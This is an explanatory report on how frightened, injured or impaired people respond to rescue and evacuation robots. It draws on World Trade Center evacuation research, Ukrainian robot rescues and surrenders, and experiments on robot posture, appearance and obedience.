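# Robots for people who are frightened, injured or impaired: what shapes trust and compliance

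## What are people like when they are frightened, hurt or impaired?

A rescue robot finds, reaches, supplies, talks to or carries people in danger. An evacuation robot directs or leads people out of a building or area. An AI system that controls such a robot counts as embodied AI because it acts in the physical world through a body, which may be wheeled, legged, flying or humanoid. People still control most rescue robots remotely. Either way, a robot can do little for a conscious person who will not tolerate it, and it usually needs that person to cooperate, for example by walking in a certain direction, holding still, taking water or letting go of a door.

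In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) writes that people in a rescue or an evacuation tend to be emotional, tense, confused, inattentive and easily influenced, and that they react to a robot without considering how well it is performing. Wagner notes that most human-robot interaction research concerns service, education, entertainment and health care, where people are typically relaxed, friendly, attentive and inclined to think about the robot's performance. Wagner concludes that researchers cannot assume that laboratory results will carry over to a real emergency.

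Most of that description fits what disaster researchers have recorded, but "pliable" fits less well. In the south tower of the World Trade Center in 2001, most survivors who reported hearing an official instruction to return to their offices ignored it.

### What people do in danger

Disaster researchers treat mass panic as a myth, at least as an account of what people do by default in an emergency. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a paper of recommendations for emergency planners, gives three reasons. Observers tend to apply the word "panic" afterwards to behaviour that may have been reasonable given how little people knew at the time. Case studies and reviews find that panic is rare. And survivors of fires, earthquakes and hurricanes commonly help one another, although in some evacuations people act alone and get in each other's way.

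Some newer evidence is less encouraging. Akbarzadeh, Moshashaei and colleagues (2025), in *Visitor responses to emergency evacuation*, collected 749 questionnaires from visitors to the Grand Bazaar of Tabriz, a covered market in Iran. Competitive behaviour such as pushing was reported by 44.2 per cent, and only 8.4 per cent showed a strong willingness to help others. Moussaïd and Trauernicht (2016), in *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma*, found more cooperation in a game where players under time and money pressure chose how much risk to take for others. Players took as much risk in the simulated emergency as in normal conditions, though fewer people got help because time was short. The pressure also amplified whatever inclination to cooperate players already had. Neither study observed people fleeing real danger, and people can push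 in a packed passage while thinking clearly, so neither undermines the case against mass panic. The bazaar figures are still a reason not to rely on bystanders for help.

Slowness is the more consistent problem. Fire engineers compare how long people need to get out (the required safe egress time) with how long they have (the available safe egress time). Shalabi notes in *Minimizing Evacuation Response Times in Fires* that the delay before people set off is a significant part of the time they need, and that its length is uncertain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which investigated the World Trade Center disaster, reported simulations of a partial evacuation in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communication* (2005). In a partial evacuation, people on the fire floor and the floors next to it move down to just below the fire. This would take about 4 minutes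 if everyone left at once, and about 11 if people waited between zero and ten minutes before leaving.

People spend much of the delay talking, which sociologists call milling. They ask each other what is happening, propose what to do and decide together. They also look for the people they came with. NIST's *Analysis of Published Accounts of the World Trade Center Evacuation* (2005), by Fahy and Proulx, describes the psychologist Jonathan Sime's "affiliation model", in which people in a fire move towards familiar people and places, regroup before leaving, and go out the way they came in. *A Social Force Model of the Evacuation from a Big Box Store* (2026) adds that familiarity may be the most important influence on which exit people choose when they know of no other, and that a group may walk at the pace of its slowest member. If a robot directs one member of a family to an unmarked fire door,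 that person may therefore head for the front entrance or stay with the rest of the family instead.

People also tend to follow others, as over 90 per cent of the respondents in Tabriz did. Fahy and Proulx analysed published stories of World Trade Center survivors, 191 of whom described some social influence on their decisions. About half of those 191 went along with co-workers or a group, 28 did what a boss or other authority figure told them, and 66 took the lead themselves.

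Others freeze, doing nothing even though they are in danger and able to move. It is hard to tell from the World Trade Center evidence how many people do this. Fahy and Proulx sorted survivors into those who left at once, left shortly after, delayed, stayed or were stuck, which doesn't separate people who froze from people who decided to wait. Direct observation is scarce because nobody can plan or repeat a disaster, as *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a study of an evacuation drill, notes.

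### The World Trade Center, 1993 and 2001

People evacuated the twin towers of New York's World Trade Center after attacks in 1993 and 2001, and researchers questioned survivors both times. On 26 February 1993, shortly after noon, a bomb exploded in the underground garage and killed six people. The blast disabled the emergency communication system, so nobody could give central instructions. Smoke rose through the lift shafts and stairwells, and within about a minute visibility on the 44th floor of the north tower had fallen to 30 centimetres, according to one investigation that NIST cites. Just over an hour later, the emergency lighting on the stairs failed. People from the upper floors took between one and a half and three hours to get down. They stayed orderly, which Fahy and Proulx attribute partly to being among colleagues and partly to not realising how severe the explosion had been.

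Some people left the World Trade Center very late after the 1993 bombing. Wagner, citing an earlier paper by Fahy, writes that people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. NIST's chronology instead has the office floors clear by about 4 p.m., roughly four hours after the blast, with only people stuck in lifts remaining. This conflict is unresolved, but there is no doubt that people waited a long time. Newsday's 1993 report *Rescue workers attend to victim at scene of blast yesterday* described thousands of people waiting hours for someone to lead them off smoke-filled floors. The main survey of behaviour that day, reported in *Human Behavior In The World Trade Center Evacuation* (Fahy and Proulx, 1997), probably overstates how competently people behaved, because it was sent to about 1,600 members of the buildings' own fire safety teams, of whom just over 400 replied.

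On 11 September 2001 an aircraft hit the north tower of the World Trade Center at 8.46 a.m. Staff in the lobby tried repeatedly to broadcast an order to evacuate, but the impact had wrecked the equipment and no one upstairs heard it. NIST later telephoned 803 randomly chosen survivors of the two towers. In the north tower the median time before setting off was 3 minutes on the lower and middle floors, but 5 minutes on the floors just below the impact. NIST found that the best predictors of delay were which floor someone was on, whether they met signs of danger such as smoke, and whether they looked for more information. About 16 employees on the 64th floor, however, discussed the situation in a conference room for around an hour before they left.

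*How World Trade Center Evacuees Left WTC Area Following Attacks* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports a survey in which about 40 per cent of evacuees delayed further after deciding to leave, to collect keys, laptops, handbags or files. In the same survey, 28 per cent said they did not know where to go, which is a more useful finding for anyone designing a guide.

The loudspeakers in the south tower worked. At about 9 a.m. staff announced that the building was secure and that occupants should return to their offices. A second announcement, within a minute of the second aircraft striking the tower at 9.03, told people to begin evacuating if conditions on their floor warranted it. Fahy and Proulx found 96 south-tower survivors whose published accounts mentioned the first announcement. Of these, 69 disregarded it and kept going down, and 16 stayed in their offices or turned back. The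 message was audible and clear, so misunderstanding does not explain the refusals. One survivor recalled noticing that the announcement did not match what was visible outside.

Fahy and Proulx warn that the media accounts behind these figures are not a representative sample. A worse problem is that the accounts come only from survivors. Anyone who obeyed, went back up and died left no account, so the true share who complied may well have been higher. Even so, the figures show that many frightened people will check an instruction against what they can see. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* reports that in small incidents, people may refuse decontamination when nobody has properly explained why they need it. Officials who expect panic tend to withhold information, which helps to cause the refusals they want to avoid.

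### What a person can take in

Stress is a normal response to a fire, and Fahy and Proulx call it necessary because it gets people moving. It increases when the threat to oneself or others is greater, when the danger is sudden, when time is short, when there is more to see and hear at once, and when a person is physically exerting themselves or injured. Decisions are also harder, because survival may depend on them, options disappear within minutes, and the information is ambiguous and incomplete.

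Stress also narrows attention. A frightened person focuses on whatever seems most urgent, such as a child or a blocked door, and can miss a sign or a voice they would normally notice. Long instructions are hardest to follow, because the listener has to remember the first step while hearing the third. Only 25 of the 435 survivors in the published accounts mentioned building alarms, and 11 of those said they had heard none. Inattention may explain this, but the alarms may also have been damaged, and people leave out many details when they talk to a journalist.

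The surroundings can also make some ways of communicating unusable. If visibility is only thirty centimetres, a person across a corridor can't see a robot's pointing arm or screen. Alarms, shouting and machinery drown out speech. Dust gets into eyes and throats, so a trapped person may be unable to look at a robot or answer it. Simple aids can still work. Some survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack praised the glowing stripes that the buildings' owner had added to the stairs after the 1993 bombing, which people could follow in the dark.

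Impairments that a person had before the emergency add to these effects. A deaf person can't hear a loudspeaker and may depend on lip-reading, which smoke or a breathing mask prevents. Someone with low vision may hear a robot clearly but not see which way it is pointing. Dementia can make a person forget an instruction before acting on it, and can leave them unable to work out what an unfamiliar machine is. A small child may understand the words and still refuse to leave without a parent. A person who speaks another language may recognize that a message is urgent without understanding it.

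Much impairment is invisible. Six per cent of the survivors in NIST's telephone survey reported a mobility problem that slowed them down. The most common causes were recent injuries, medication and medical treatment, and few used wheelchairs. Shalabi also lists illness and lack of sleep as conditions that lengthen reaction time. So a robot that looks only for wheelchairs and white canes will miss most of the people who need more time.

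Equipment also affects how quickly people with impairments can escape. One paraplegic man escaped from the 69th floor in both World Trade Center attacks. In 1993, helpers bounced his electric wheelchair down 26 floors and then carried him on a stretcher, and the descent took six hours. In 2001, ten people helped him down in an evacuation chair, and it took an hour and a half.

### Trust, compliance and how researchers study them

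Trust is a willingness to depend on the robot when being wrong about it would have serious consequences. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. An office worker who smells smoke trusts the robot if she would rather take its route than her own. Compliance is doing what the robot asks, for whatever reason. It is a behaviour, so an observer can record it, for example by noting whether the worker turns left when the robot points left.

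Trust and compliance can occur without each other. The 28 survivors who followed a boss or other authority figure may have thought that person knew the way, or they may have been used to doing as they were told. Their accounts show that they obeyed, but not whether they trusted the person they followed. In a crowd, someone at the back can follow the person in front, who is following a robot, and so comply with a machine he has never seen and has no opinion about.

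An older case from the same towers is an example of trust without compliance. In August 1977, after a bomb threat, many workers were reluctant to leave because they had lost wages for evacuating during earlier incidents. People can fully believe a warning and still feel unable to afford the lost pay. Doubts about their physical ability can also hold them back, however much they trust the warning. EHS Today's *1993 WTC Bombing Probably Saved Lives on 9/11* summarises interviews with 56 people caught up in the 2001 attack, who said their perceived ability to walk down the stairs, more than 80 flights for some, was one of the things that affected their decision to start. In experiments, then, a robot that scores well on a trust questionnaire may still fail to get anyone to move, and people may follow a robot because others are following it rather than because they trust it.

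Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies. For example, a visitor overtrusts a robot if they watch it lose its way and then follow it past a clearly marked exit. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the robot's reliability in the situation. With calibrated trust, the same visitor would follow the robot along a clear corridor, where it navigates well, and stop relying on it when smoke covers its cameras. The designer's aim is calibrated trust, because more trust is an improvement only where the robot's reliability justifies it.

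A teleoperated robot is one that a person controls from a distance. Wagner imagines an emergency call operator taking over a robot already inside a burning apartment building to see what is going on. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous, for example by typing its replies from the next room. This lets researchers test how people react to abilities that no robot yet has. A good result is therefore evidence about people, and provides little evidence about whether an AI system could produce the same behaviour without help.

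### Guiding people and keeping them company

Moving people out quickly and staying with someone who cannot move are different jobs with different measures of success. A robot guide has seconds to get someone's attention and needs them to do one or two simple things, and its success can be measured in minutes saved. It has to get people to stop milling about, give them a good enough reason to use an exit other than the familiar one, and cope with groups that will not split up.

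Trapped people may wait hours for rescue. In 1993 rescuers took about five hours to find and free a group of kindergarten children and several adults from a lift in the south tower, and reached the last people in the lifts about eight hours after the explosion. In 2001 firefighters dug six survivors out of the rubble, some of them after several hours. During such a wait, the person hears small, repeated requests (keep still, drink this, tell me where it hurts) and has time to judge whoever is making them. Speed matters little, and a promise that "they will be here soon" can damage trust if it proves false. Contact has some value in itself. In the published accounts, 166 survivors mentioned comfort and reassurance from firefighters who were only passing them on the stairs.

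People who are waiting for help may have to evacuate without warning. In the north tower of the World Trade Center in 2001, people who could not manage the stairs waited with their helpers at a rest station somewhere between the 12th and 20th floors. They were all ordered to leave less than ten minutes before the building collapsed. It is unclear whether everyone there survived.

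## What has happened when robots reached real people in danger?

Rescue robots have seldom reached anyone who could react to them. The roboticist Robin Murphy worked with the small tracked robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center in September 2001. Their operators steered them into gaps too narrow or too hot for people and dogs, and found human remains but no survivors. Most robots used after later earthquakes and building collapses have done similar work, carrying a camera into a space while a person outside watches the video.

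Murphy's group took EMILY, a remote-controlled buoy, to the Greek island of Lesbos in 2016, when refugees were crossing from Turkey in overcrowded boats. A lifeguard steers the buoy out to people in the water, who hold on to it until rescuers can bring them in. But someone struggling to stay afloat will grab almost anything that floats, so their use of EMILY is little evidence of whether people would follow a robot's instructions on land.

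Better evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where soldiers have driven ground robots up to frightened, often elderly civilians for them to climb onto.

### Searching rubble in Venezuela

Robots still often search without finding survivors. Two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026, killing more than 5,000 people and injuring about 16,800. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* describes how a team from the university's Biorobotics Lab worked in La Guaira, one of the worst-hit cities, from 30 June to 3 July. The team's robots look and move like snakes, so they can get into spaces that people cannot, and each has a camera at the front. Team member Darwin Mick drove a robot remotely while rescue workers and local people looked at the images.

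The team searched several sites and found no survivors. By then almost a week had passed since the earthquakes, so the chances of finding anyone alive were already poor. The searches still had some value, because crews could go elsewhere once a search showed that a site was empty. Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta who had asked the laboratory to help, said rescuers knew people were missing but didn't know where in the debris to concentrate. Carnegie Mellon University says the results also reassured relatives.

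The people who had to accept the robot in La Guaira were therefore families and rescuers standing outside. They could ask about it, and one member of the team spoke fluent Spanish. It is still unknown how someone pinned in the dark would react to a snake-like robot coming towards them.

### The rescue of Antonina Horuzha

In spring 2026, the land around Lyman, a town in the Donetsk region of eastern Ukraine, was part of the "grey zone", the contested strip between the two armies. Antonina Horuzha, 77, had lived in the same house there for 53 years until Russian forces destroyed it. She had been hiding in a basement for four months when a pause in the attacks gave her and her family a chance to leave on foot, according to Net FM's *Drone spots grandma struggling in war zone. A remarkable rescue follows*, which carries a report by Australia's 9News with quotations from Reuters.

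A 77-year-old woman near the front line in Ukraine couldn't keep up with her family, who got away. EWN's *Ukrainian troops rescue grandma from frontline using unmanned robot* describes drone footage of her moving slowly down a long road, bent over two walking sticks. Batiuk's *Ukrainian ground robot evacuates woman, 77, from grey zone* adds that later footage shows her falling. Drone operators from Ukraine's 60th Separate Mechanised Brigade saw her among the shell craters. Russian drones were watching the area, so a crewed vehicle would probably have drawn an attack. The brigade's Cerberus unit instead sent a ground robot of the kind Ukrainian soldiers use to move ammunition and wounded comrades.

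The soldiers thought about how the machine would look to her. One of them told Reuters they had wondered, "would she even understand our intentions?" In his account, which Net FM carries, they spray-painted a message on some car mats they found. The army's statement, which Batiuk quotes, instead says they covered the robot with a blanket that read "Grandma, get on", so as not to frighten her. Euromaidan Press' *Grandma, get on* (2026) says the operators placed a blanket on the platform and left the message with it. Other outlets translate the words as "get in" or "sit down".

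The blanket's position matters because a blanket draped over the robot would have hidden some of the machinery from her, whereas one on the platform would mainly have shown her where to sit. The message might have worked wherever the blanket was, or she might not have read it. Nobody can tell from one rescue which of these helped, if any did.

Horuzha walked up to the robot and climbed on. The operation took four hours and followed roads damaged by shelling. Ukrainian soldiers met her at the other end.

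In her own brief account, she had been about to turn back to the basement when the robot reached her. "Who knows what it was - how would I know?" she told Reuters. She also spoke to the BBC, and Wilkins's *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* quotes her as having thought she did not have the strength to go on: "I thought I'd lie among the trees and that would be it." She doesn't mention the blanket or the message in either remark.

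Euromaidan Press writes that she "trusted" the operators, but this is an inference from the fact that she got on. She may well have trusted them, but someone who expects to die by the roadside has a reason to board a machine she can't identify even if she has serious doubts about it. Her alternatives were to keep walking, which she could hardly do, or to go back to the basement. Boarding was also easy, since she only had to sit down. And unlike the announcement in the south tower in 2001, the offer of a lift matched everything she could see around her.

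Accounts differ on how much the robot did by itself. Euronews' *Elderly woman rescued by autonomous robot near Ukraine frontline* (2026) calls it an autonomous vehicle, while Wilkins describes it as remote-guided, which fits the soldiers' story much better. Remote control is also normal for such vehicles. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), their autonomous functions tend to be narrow, such as highlighting enemy positions the system has identified. In Horuzha's case, soldiers noticed her, decided she was worth the risk, guessed that the robot might scare her and improvised a remedy. The rescue is good evidence that a robot can carry out a humane plan, but the soldiers made the plan without needing an AI system to devise it.

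Even the date of the rescue is uncertain. Military Times (2026) gives 25 April, the day the army released the video, but a later Business Insider article puts the rescue in early April.

### Four people who arranged their own evacuation

That Business Insider article is mainly about another rescue near Lyman, which the Ukrainian army announced on 13 May 2026. Westfield's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Carry a New Type of Payload* reproduces it. The commander of the robot company involved, call sign "Greek", said his operators were driving a robot on a supply mission when a woman came up to it and asked for help. Shrapnel had wounded her neighbour, and a group of four elderly people wanted to leave.

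The soldiers and the residents then agreed on a date, time, place and procedure. The operators later drove a four-wheeled buggy, able to carry about 500 kilograms, about 16 kilometres to the group and gave instructions through its two-way voice link. Once all four were aboard, the operators drove the buggy back to a river crossing, where soldiers took the passengers on by boat.

The army's version starts differently. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Unit Pulls Off Daring Three-Stage Rescue of Civilians* (2026) quotes the Third Army Corps as saying that the group reached a Ukrainian position and asked for help there. Donetsk Regional State Administration's *A unique operation* (2026) also says the request was made at a military position. If Greek's version is right, it is the more interesting one, because a civilian under shelling saw a passing cargo robot and treated it as a way to reach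 its operators. In the army's version, she may have spoken to soldiers in person, and the robot was just the transport they sent.

In both versions the passengers knew that a robot was coming, who had sent it and where it would take them. Horuzha knew none of this and had only a few painted words to go on, while the passengers could also ask questions over a voice link. The voice link may not explain why the evacuation went smoothly, because the passengers had asked to leave and had helped to plan the trip before the buggy set out, and they might have climbed on without it.

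### Robots with soldiers beside them

In several other rescues, the robot was closer to a motorised stretcher or cart. Gwara Media reports that soldiers of Ukraine's 57th Motorised Brigade were delivering supplies near Vovchansk, in the Kharkiv region, on the night of 13 May 2026 when they came across an 85-year-old disabled woman and her son. The soldiers changed their mission within ten minutes. They lifted the woman onto a ground robot and guided her son, who had a head injury, as he walked beside it. The unit had used cars for such evacuations until Russian drones made that impossible.

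The same month, paratroopers helped an elderly woman from Dobropillia who had reached their positions and asked to leave. *How Ukrainian Troops Defied Drones and Used a Ground Robot* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes how a robot carried her belongings while she walked several kilometres with the soldiers, hiding repeatedly from drones. *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in September the K-2 brigade used a robot to carry out civilians whom a Russian drone had wounded in their house, and that soldiers walked the whole route to protect them.

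In all three cases people were relying on soldiers they could see and talk to. A disabled woman whom soldiers lift onto a platform is complying with the soldiers, and it's hard to say that she is complying with the robot at all. These cases suggest that a robot can be useful to rescue teams without earning anyone's trust, as long as a person can stay with the casualty. But armies and fire services want robots mostly for places where no person can be present.

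### Following a drone

During the operation that rescued Horuzha, flying drones also escorted three other civilians who were leaving on foot to an armoured vehicle, where soldiers took over. Following drones is more demanding than sitting on a platform, because people have to keep walking, keep the drones in sight and accept their choice of direction, in a place where drones regularly kill people. The army statement that Batiuk quotes leaves out how the three knew that these drones were friendly and whether anyone had contacted them first.

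Sometimes a civilian initiates contact. Greer (2026), in *Ukrainian Drone Spots SOS, Sparking 3-Day Rescue From Frontline Village*, reports that a drone operator noticed an SOS sign outside a ruined house in the Donetsk region in August 2026. A couple, the last residents of their village, had been depending on a drone to see them, and the rescue took three days.

Some residents have become used to ground robots as well. *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) describes a video, released by the interior ministry in October, of a local person removing obstacles from a robot's path. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in November two people on bicycles stopped and pulled a robot out of the mud with a rope. None of these people seems to have been afraid of the robots.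 They presumably knew whose robots they were, and after years of war a robot on the road may be an ordinary sight. A resident of Paris or Chicago who meets a robot for the first time in a smoke-filled corridor would have no such experience and might not be as calm.

### Wounded soldiers

Robots have had the most contact with injured people during casualty evacuations. Military Times reports that one Ukrainian medical battalion carried out six robotic evacuations in one day in April 2026. However, there is little information on what the passengers thought of the experience.

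*The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), based on interviews from July and August that year, explains why soldiers accept evacuation by robot. Drones have made it almost impossible to fetch the wounded in armoured vehicles, and robots are smaller, quieter and harder to see. In one case, robots brought back three wounded soldiers who had been stuck near the front for more than a month.

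Soldiers also have good reasons to hesitate. If the robot breaks down or loses its radio or satellite signal, it can leave a wounded person in the open under enemy drones. Units therefore try to give each robot several separate communication links. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told the Small Wars Journal that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one because of an operator's mistake and the other to a drone. That loss rate of about 3 per cent covers all the unit's missions, so the risk to a passenger could be higher or lower. Accepting a risk of that size may be reasonable for a soldier who will otherwise bleed for days, and it would be wrong to call it overtrust.

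The operator may know very little about the passenger. In an interview for EMPR's *In Her First Month of Service, She Evacuated a Wounded Comrade*, Oleksandra Grinch, a 19-year-old who drove a robot on a six-hour evacuation, recalled worrying on the way back about whether the man was still alive. She handed him over to the medics and learned nothing more about him. If that is typical, units are losing a lot of information about what the ride is like for the wounded and whether a voice, a strap or a different speed would have made it more bearable.

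### Soldiers who surrender to robots

Ukrainian forces also report that Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots. In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced what it called the first capture of enemy soldiers by unmanned systems alone. According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, a flying drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up the entrance to a dugout in the Kharkiv region. As a second ground robot approached, two surviving soldiers held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. The Kyiv Independent (2025) adds that drones then guided the prisoners out of the combat zone.

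The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) appears to describe the same operation, but in its account the robot launched a rocket and broadcast the message "Surrender or die", and 17 soldiers came out. The reports give no obvious way to reconcile that number with the two in the other account.

The Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid said in January 2026 that one of its armed robots had captured three soldiers. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* calls it an AI robot in the headline but a remotely operated vehicle in the text. In April President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that unmanned systems had taken a position and that its occupiers had surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* tried to identify the operation. The best match was an attack north of Kharkiv the previous December, but the Wall Street Journal's report on that attack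 mentioned no surrender. A brigade spokesperson had told the newspaper that troops found bodies when they entered the position. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered thanks to unmanned systems over one winter, according to the Lowy Institute.

These soldiers complied because they expected to die if they didn't, so they shouldn't be counted as people who trusted a robot. Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) reports an officer's account of soldiers who gave up after hearing a machine gun nearby. They didn't know that a robot was firing it, so they can't have had any attitude towards the robot.

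A surrendering soldier does have to rely on the enemy to stop shooting, and Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme depends on this. According to 404 Media, a Russian soldier could text in advance, arrange a time, wait for a drone and follow it across the lines with raised hands. That soldier had time to think and was risking his life on a promise. This looks more like trust than anything that happened in the dugout, although he is trusting the people who made the promise rather than the drone, and the danger of staying put still pushes him to accept.

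People who obey a robot willingly and people who obey it out of fear look alike on video, which is a practical worry for anyone designing a rescue robot. In both cases, a person walks towards the machine and does as it indicates. Military Times describes the same class of Ukrainian robot, and sometimes the same robot, hauling ammunition and collecting civilians within a week. A civilian who climbs onto one may be grateful for the lift, or may be afraid of what happens to people who refuse.

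### How far to believe the reports

Almost everything known about these encounters comes from a Ukrainian military unit, a ministry or a manufacturer, often as edited video. Armies at war have an interest in appearing humane and technically advanced. Horuzha's interviews with the BBC and Reuters are valuable partly because they are among the few statements by someone a robot reached.

In October 2026, Novinky.cz's *Ukrajinský robot uvízl na cestě, zachránila ho babička na kole* (2026), a Czech report drawing on Ukrainian media, reported that an older woman on a bicycle helped soldiers recover a robot that a mine had damaged in the Sumy region. Ilyukhin's *Украинские боевики заставили пожилую женщину помогать на линии фронта* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Vesti, apparently describes the same event, but cites Russian security officials who claim that Ukrainian troops forced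 her to help. Vesti is not a neutral source and offers no evidence of force. The Ukrainian account doesn't include the woman's own explanation, so it doesn't establish why she helped.

The number of missions makes the selection problem worse. Mukhina reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026 alone. Only a handful of civilian rescues have been publicised, but this doesn't imply a low success rate, because most missions deliver supplies and never involve a civilian. Still, with so many robots on the roads, there must have been other meetings with residents. Some of those people may have hidden, run away or refused to get on, and a unit has little reason to publish a video of that.

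The rescues also lack a comparison group. No unit has sent some robots with a blanket and some without, and it would be unethical to try this on people under fire. The closest comparison is with what people did when no robot came. Infobae's *La mujer ucraniana de 77 años que caminó 15 kilómetros* (2026), a Spanish translation of a New York Times report, describes Nina Ivanova, who was also 77 and from Lyman. Rescue teams had stopped entering the town, so she and her two daughters walked 15 kilometres to get out, under skies full of drones. She had thought her chances were the same whether she stayed or left.

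Ivanova, Horuzha and the party of four had all decided to leave before any robot was involved. Persuading people to leave is probably harder than transporting those who already want to go. Greek told Business Insider that many of those who remain in the grey zone don't want to abandon the homes they grew up in, or are worried about moving a sick relative. Some fear they couldn't afford to live elsewhere, and some are waiting for the war to end. No published rescue shows a robot, or the soldier speaking through it, persuading such a person to leave.

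## Does a robot's appearance frighten or reassure people?

A robot's appearance affects how safe people feel near it, so the soldiers who used a blanket to make their robot less alarming to Antonina Horuzha had good reason to do so. Experiments provide much less evidence that appearance determines whether people do what a robot asks. The main exception is branding that makes a robot look as if it has a legitimate job.

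### Why rescue robots look as they do

Engineers choose a rescue robot's body mainly for the ground it has to cross. Tracks grip loose debris and can climb stairs. Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe Spot* that legs cope better than wheels with obstacles and uneven ground. A snake-like body suits narrow gaps, like those in the rubble in Venezuela. The casing has to keep out heat, water and dust, and the robot has to be cheap enough for a crew to risk losing it. A face helps with none of this, and a head on a neck can break or catch on debris. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) likewise observe in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* that military robots are built for function before design, so they tend to look more like machines than people.

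A designer usually can't choose between a humanoid robot and a box-shaped one on tracks. Posture, colour, markings, lights and sometimes height are easier to change.

### A robot that stands tall or crouches

Hashimoto and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, tested the effect of posture with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the "dominant" version, Spot trotted on straight legs with its arm raised. In the "submissive" version, it crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in. Both versions had a top speed of half a metre per second. Each of the 21 volunteers met the robot 16 times head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and 16 times at a crossing, and experienced both postures in both places.

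On a five-point scale of perceived safety (how safe people feel), the submissive robot averaged 3.5 and the dominant one 3.2 (t = 4.5, p < 0.001). The paper gives no standardised effect size, but the raw gap of 0.3 points is small. The place mattered about as much, with averages of 3.2 in the corridor and 3.5 at the crossing. Eleven of the 21 participants had a worse impression of the dominant robot, which they called intimidating, scary or arrogant. Some disliked the way it seemed to look at them, because they mistook the hand at the end of its arm for a face.

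The robot's posture made no detectable difference to how people walked. They kept about the same distance from both versions (p = 0.5) and took about the same time to pass them (p = 0.07). At the crossing, people went first in 81.5 per cent of trials, whichever version they met. But the experiment gave people little freedom to vary how they walked, because the corridor was narrow and the researchers had told everyone to walk at a moderate speed towards a mark and avoid a collision.

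People who had already met Spot in person felt less safe with it than those who knew it only from photos and videos, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The 11 people who had met it gave it 3.3 on average, against 3.5 from the other 10 (p = 0.03). The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that familiarity causes unease. Still, some volunteers said they became less confident during the session, after Spot stumbled or moved inconsistently. A fire service that hopes to reassure the public with demonstrations should probably make sure the robot works well first.

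All the volunteers already knew of Spot, most of them liked it, and their average age was 28. They were also on their feet, whereas someone lying injured on the floor would have to look up even at the crouching version.

### Humanlike, animal-like or plainly mechanical

The argument for a humanlike robot is that people already know how to read a human body, and may give the robot some of the authority of the firefighter or nurse it stands in for. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, found some support for this when they showed 46 people videos of TIAGo, a robot with a humanlike upper body, and of another robot that was a small box on wheels. When a robot announced a fire and asked people to follow it, 93 per cent said they would follow TIAGo and 79 per cent said they would follow the box. One reason participants gave was that TIAGo's broad shoulders made it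 look like a policeman or a guide.

The order reversed for other requests. When asked to hand over identification, 38 per cent of people said they would comply with the box and 25 per cent with TIAGo. For unplugging another robot's cable, the figures were 88 and 66 per cent. Some people found the box cute and unthreatening. People reported only what they would do, and the sample was small. The gap for the fire amounts to about six people at most. Still, the results suggest that the same body can seem suited to one job but not another.

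A common argument against humanlike robots is the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until a robot that looks almost human makes them uneasy. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, describes earlier findings as inconclusive. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people videos of someone abusing a robot. Viewers rated a two-legged robot with a basic human form eeriest and a six-legged, spider-like one least eerie. But the abuse differed between videos, which could have affected the ratings, and viewers didn't have to do anything a robot asked.

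To measure behaviour directly, Haring and colleagues had participants practise finding military vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach gave them feedback. The first four times participants asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising, and the researchers timed how long they carried on. The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). Both robots had the same synthetic voice.

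| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 air force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,292 seconds | 1,656 seconds |
| Nao (small humanoid) | 574 seconds | 527 seconds |
| Modified Roomba | 588 seconds | 685 seconds |
| Baxter (humanoid, about six feet tall) | not used | 469 seconds |

Among the civilians, Nao and the Roomba differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, while the human beat both by about 1.4. The cadets persisted longest for the least humanlike robot, though the differences between robots could be due to chance. With only 20 to 27 people per coach, the experiments could have missed a modest effect of body shape, but probably not one as large as the gap between a robot and a person.

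Other obedience experiments suggest the same. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) describes one in which 86 per cent of participants obeyed a man in a lab coat for the full 80 minutes, and 46 per cent obeyed a 58-centimetre Nao with a childlike voice. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* reports that about half of participants continued a tedious task for a robot, and found no effect of the robot's body type. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, lists several more studies in which humanlikeness made no significant difference to compliance. McClurg also cites one exception, where people more often obeyed a robot security guard if they saw it as humanlike. The causation could run the other way, since people who take a guard seriously may be more likely to see it as humanlike.

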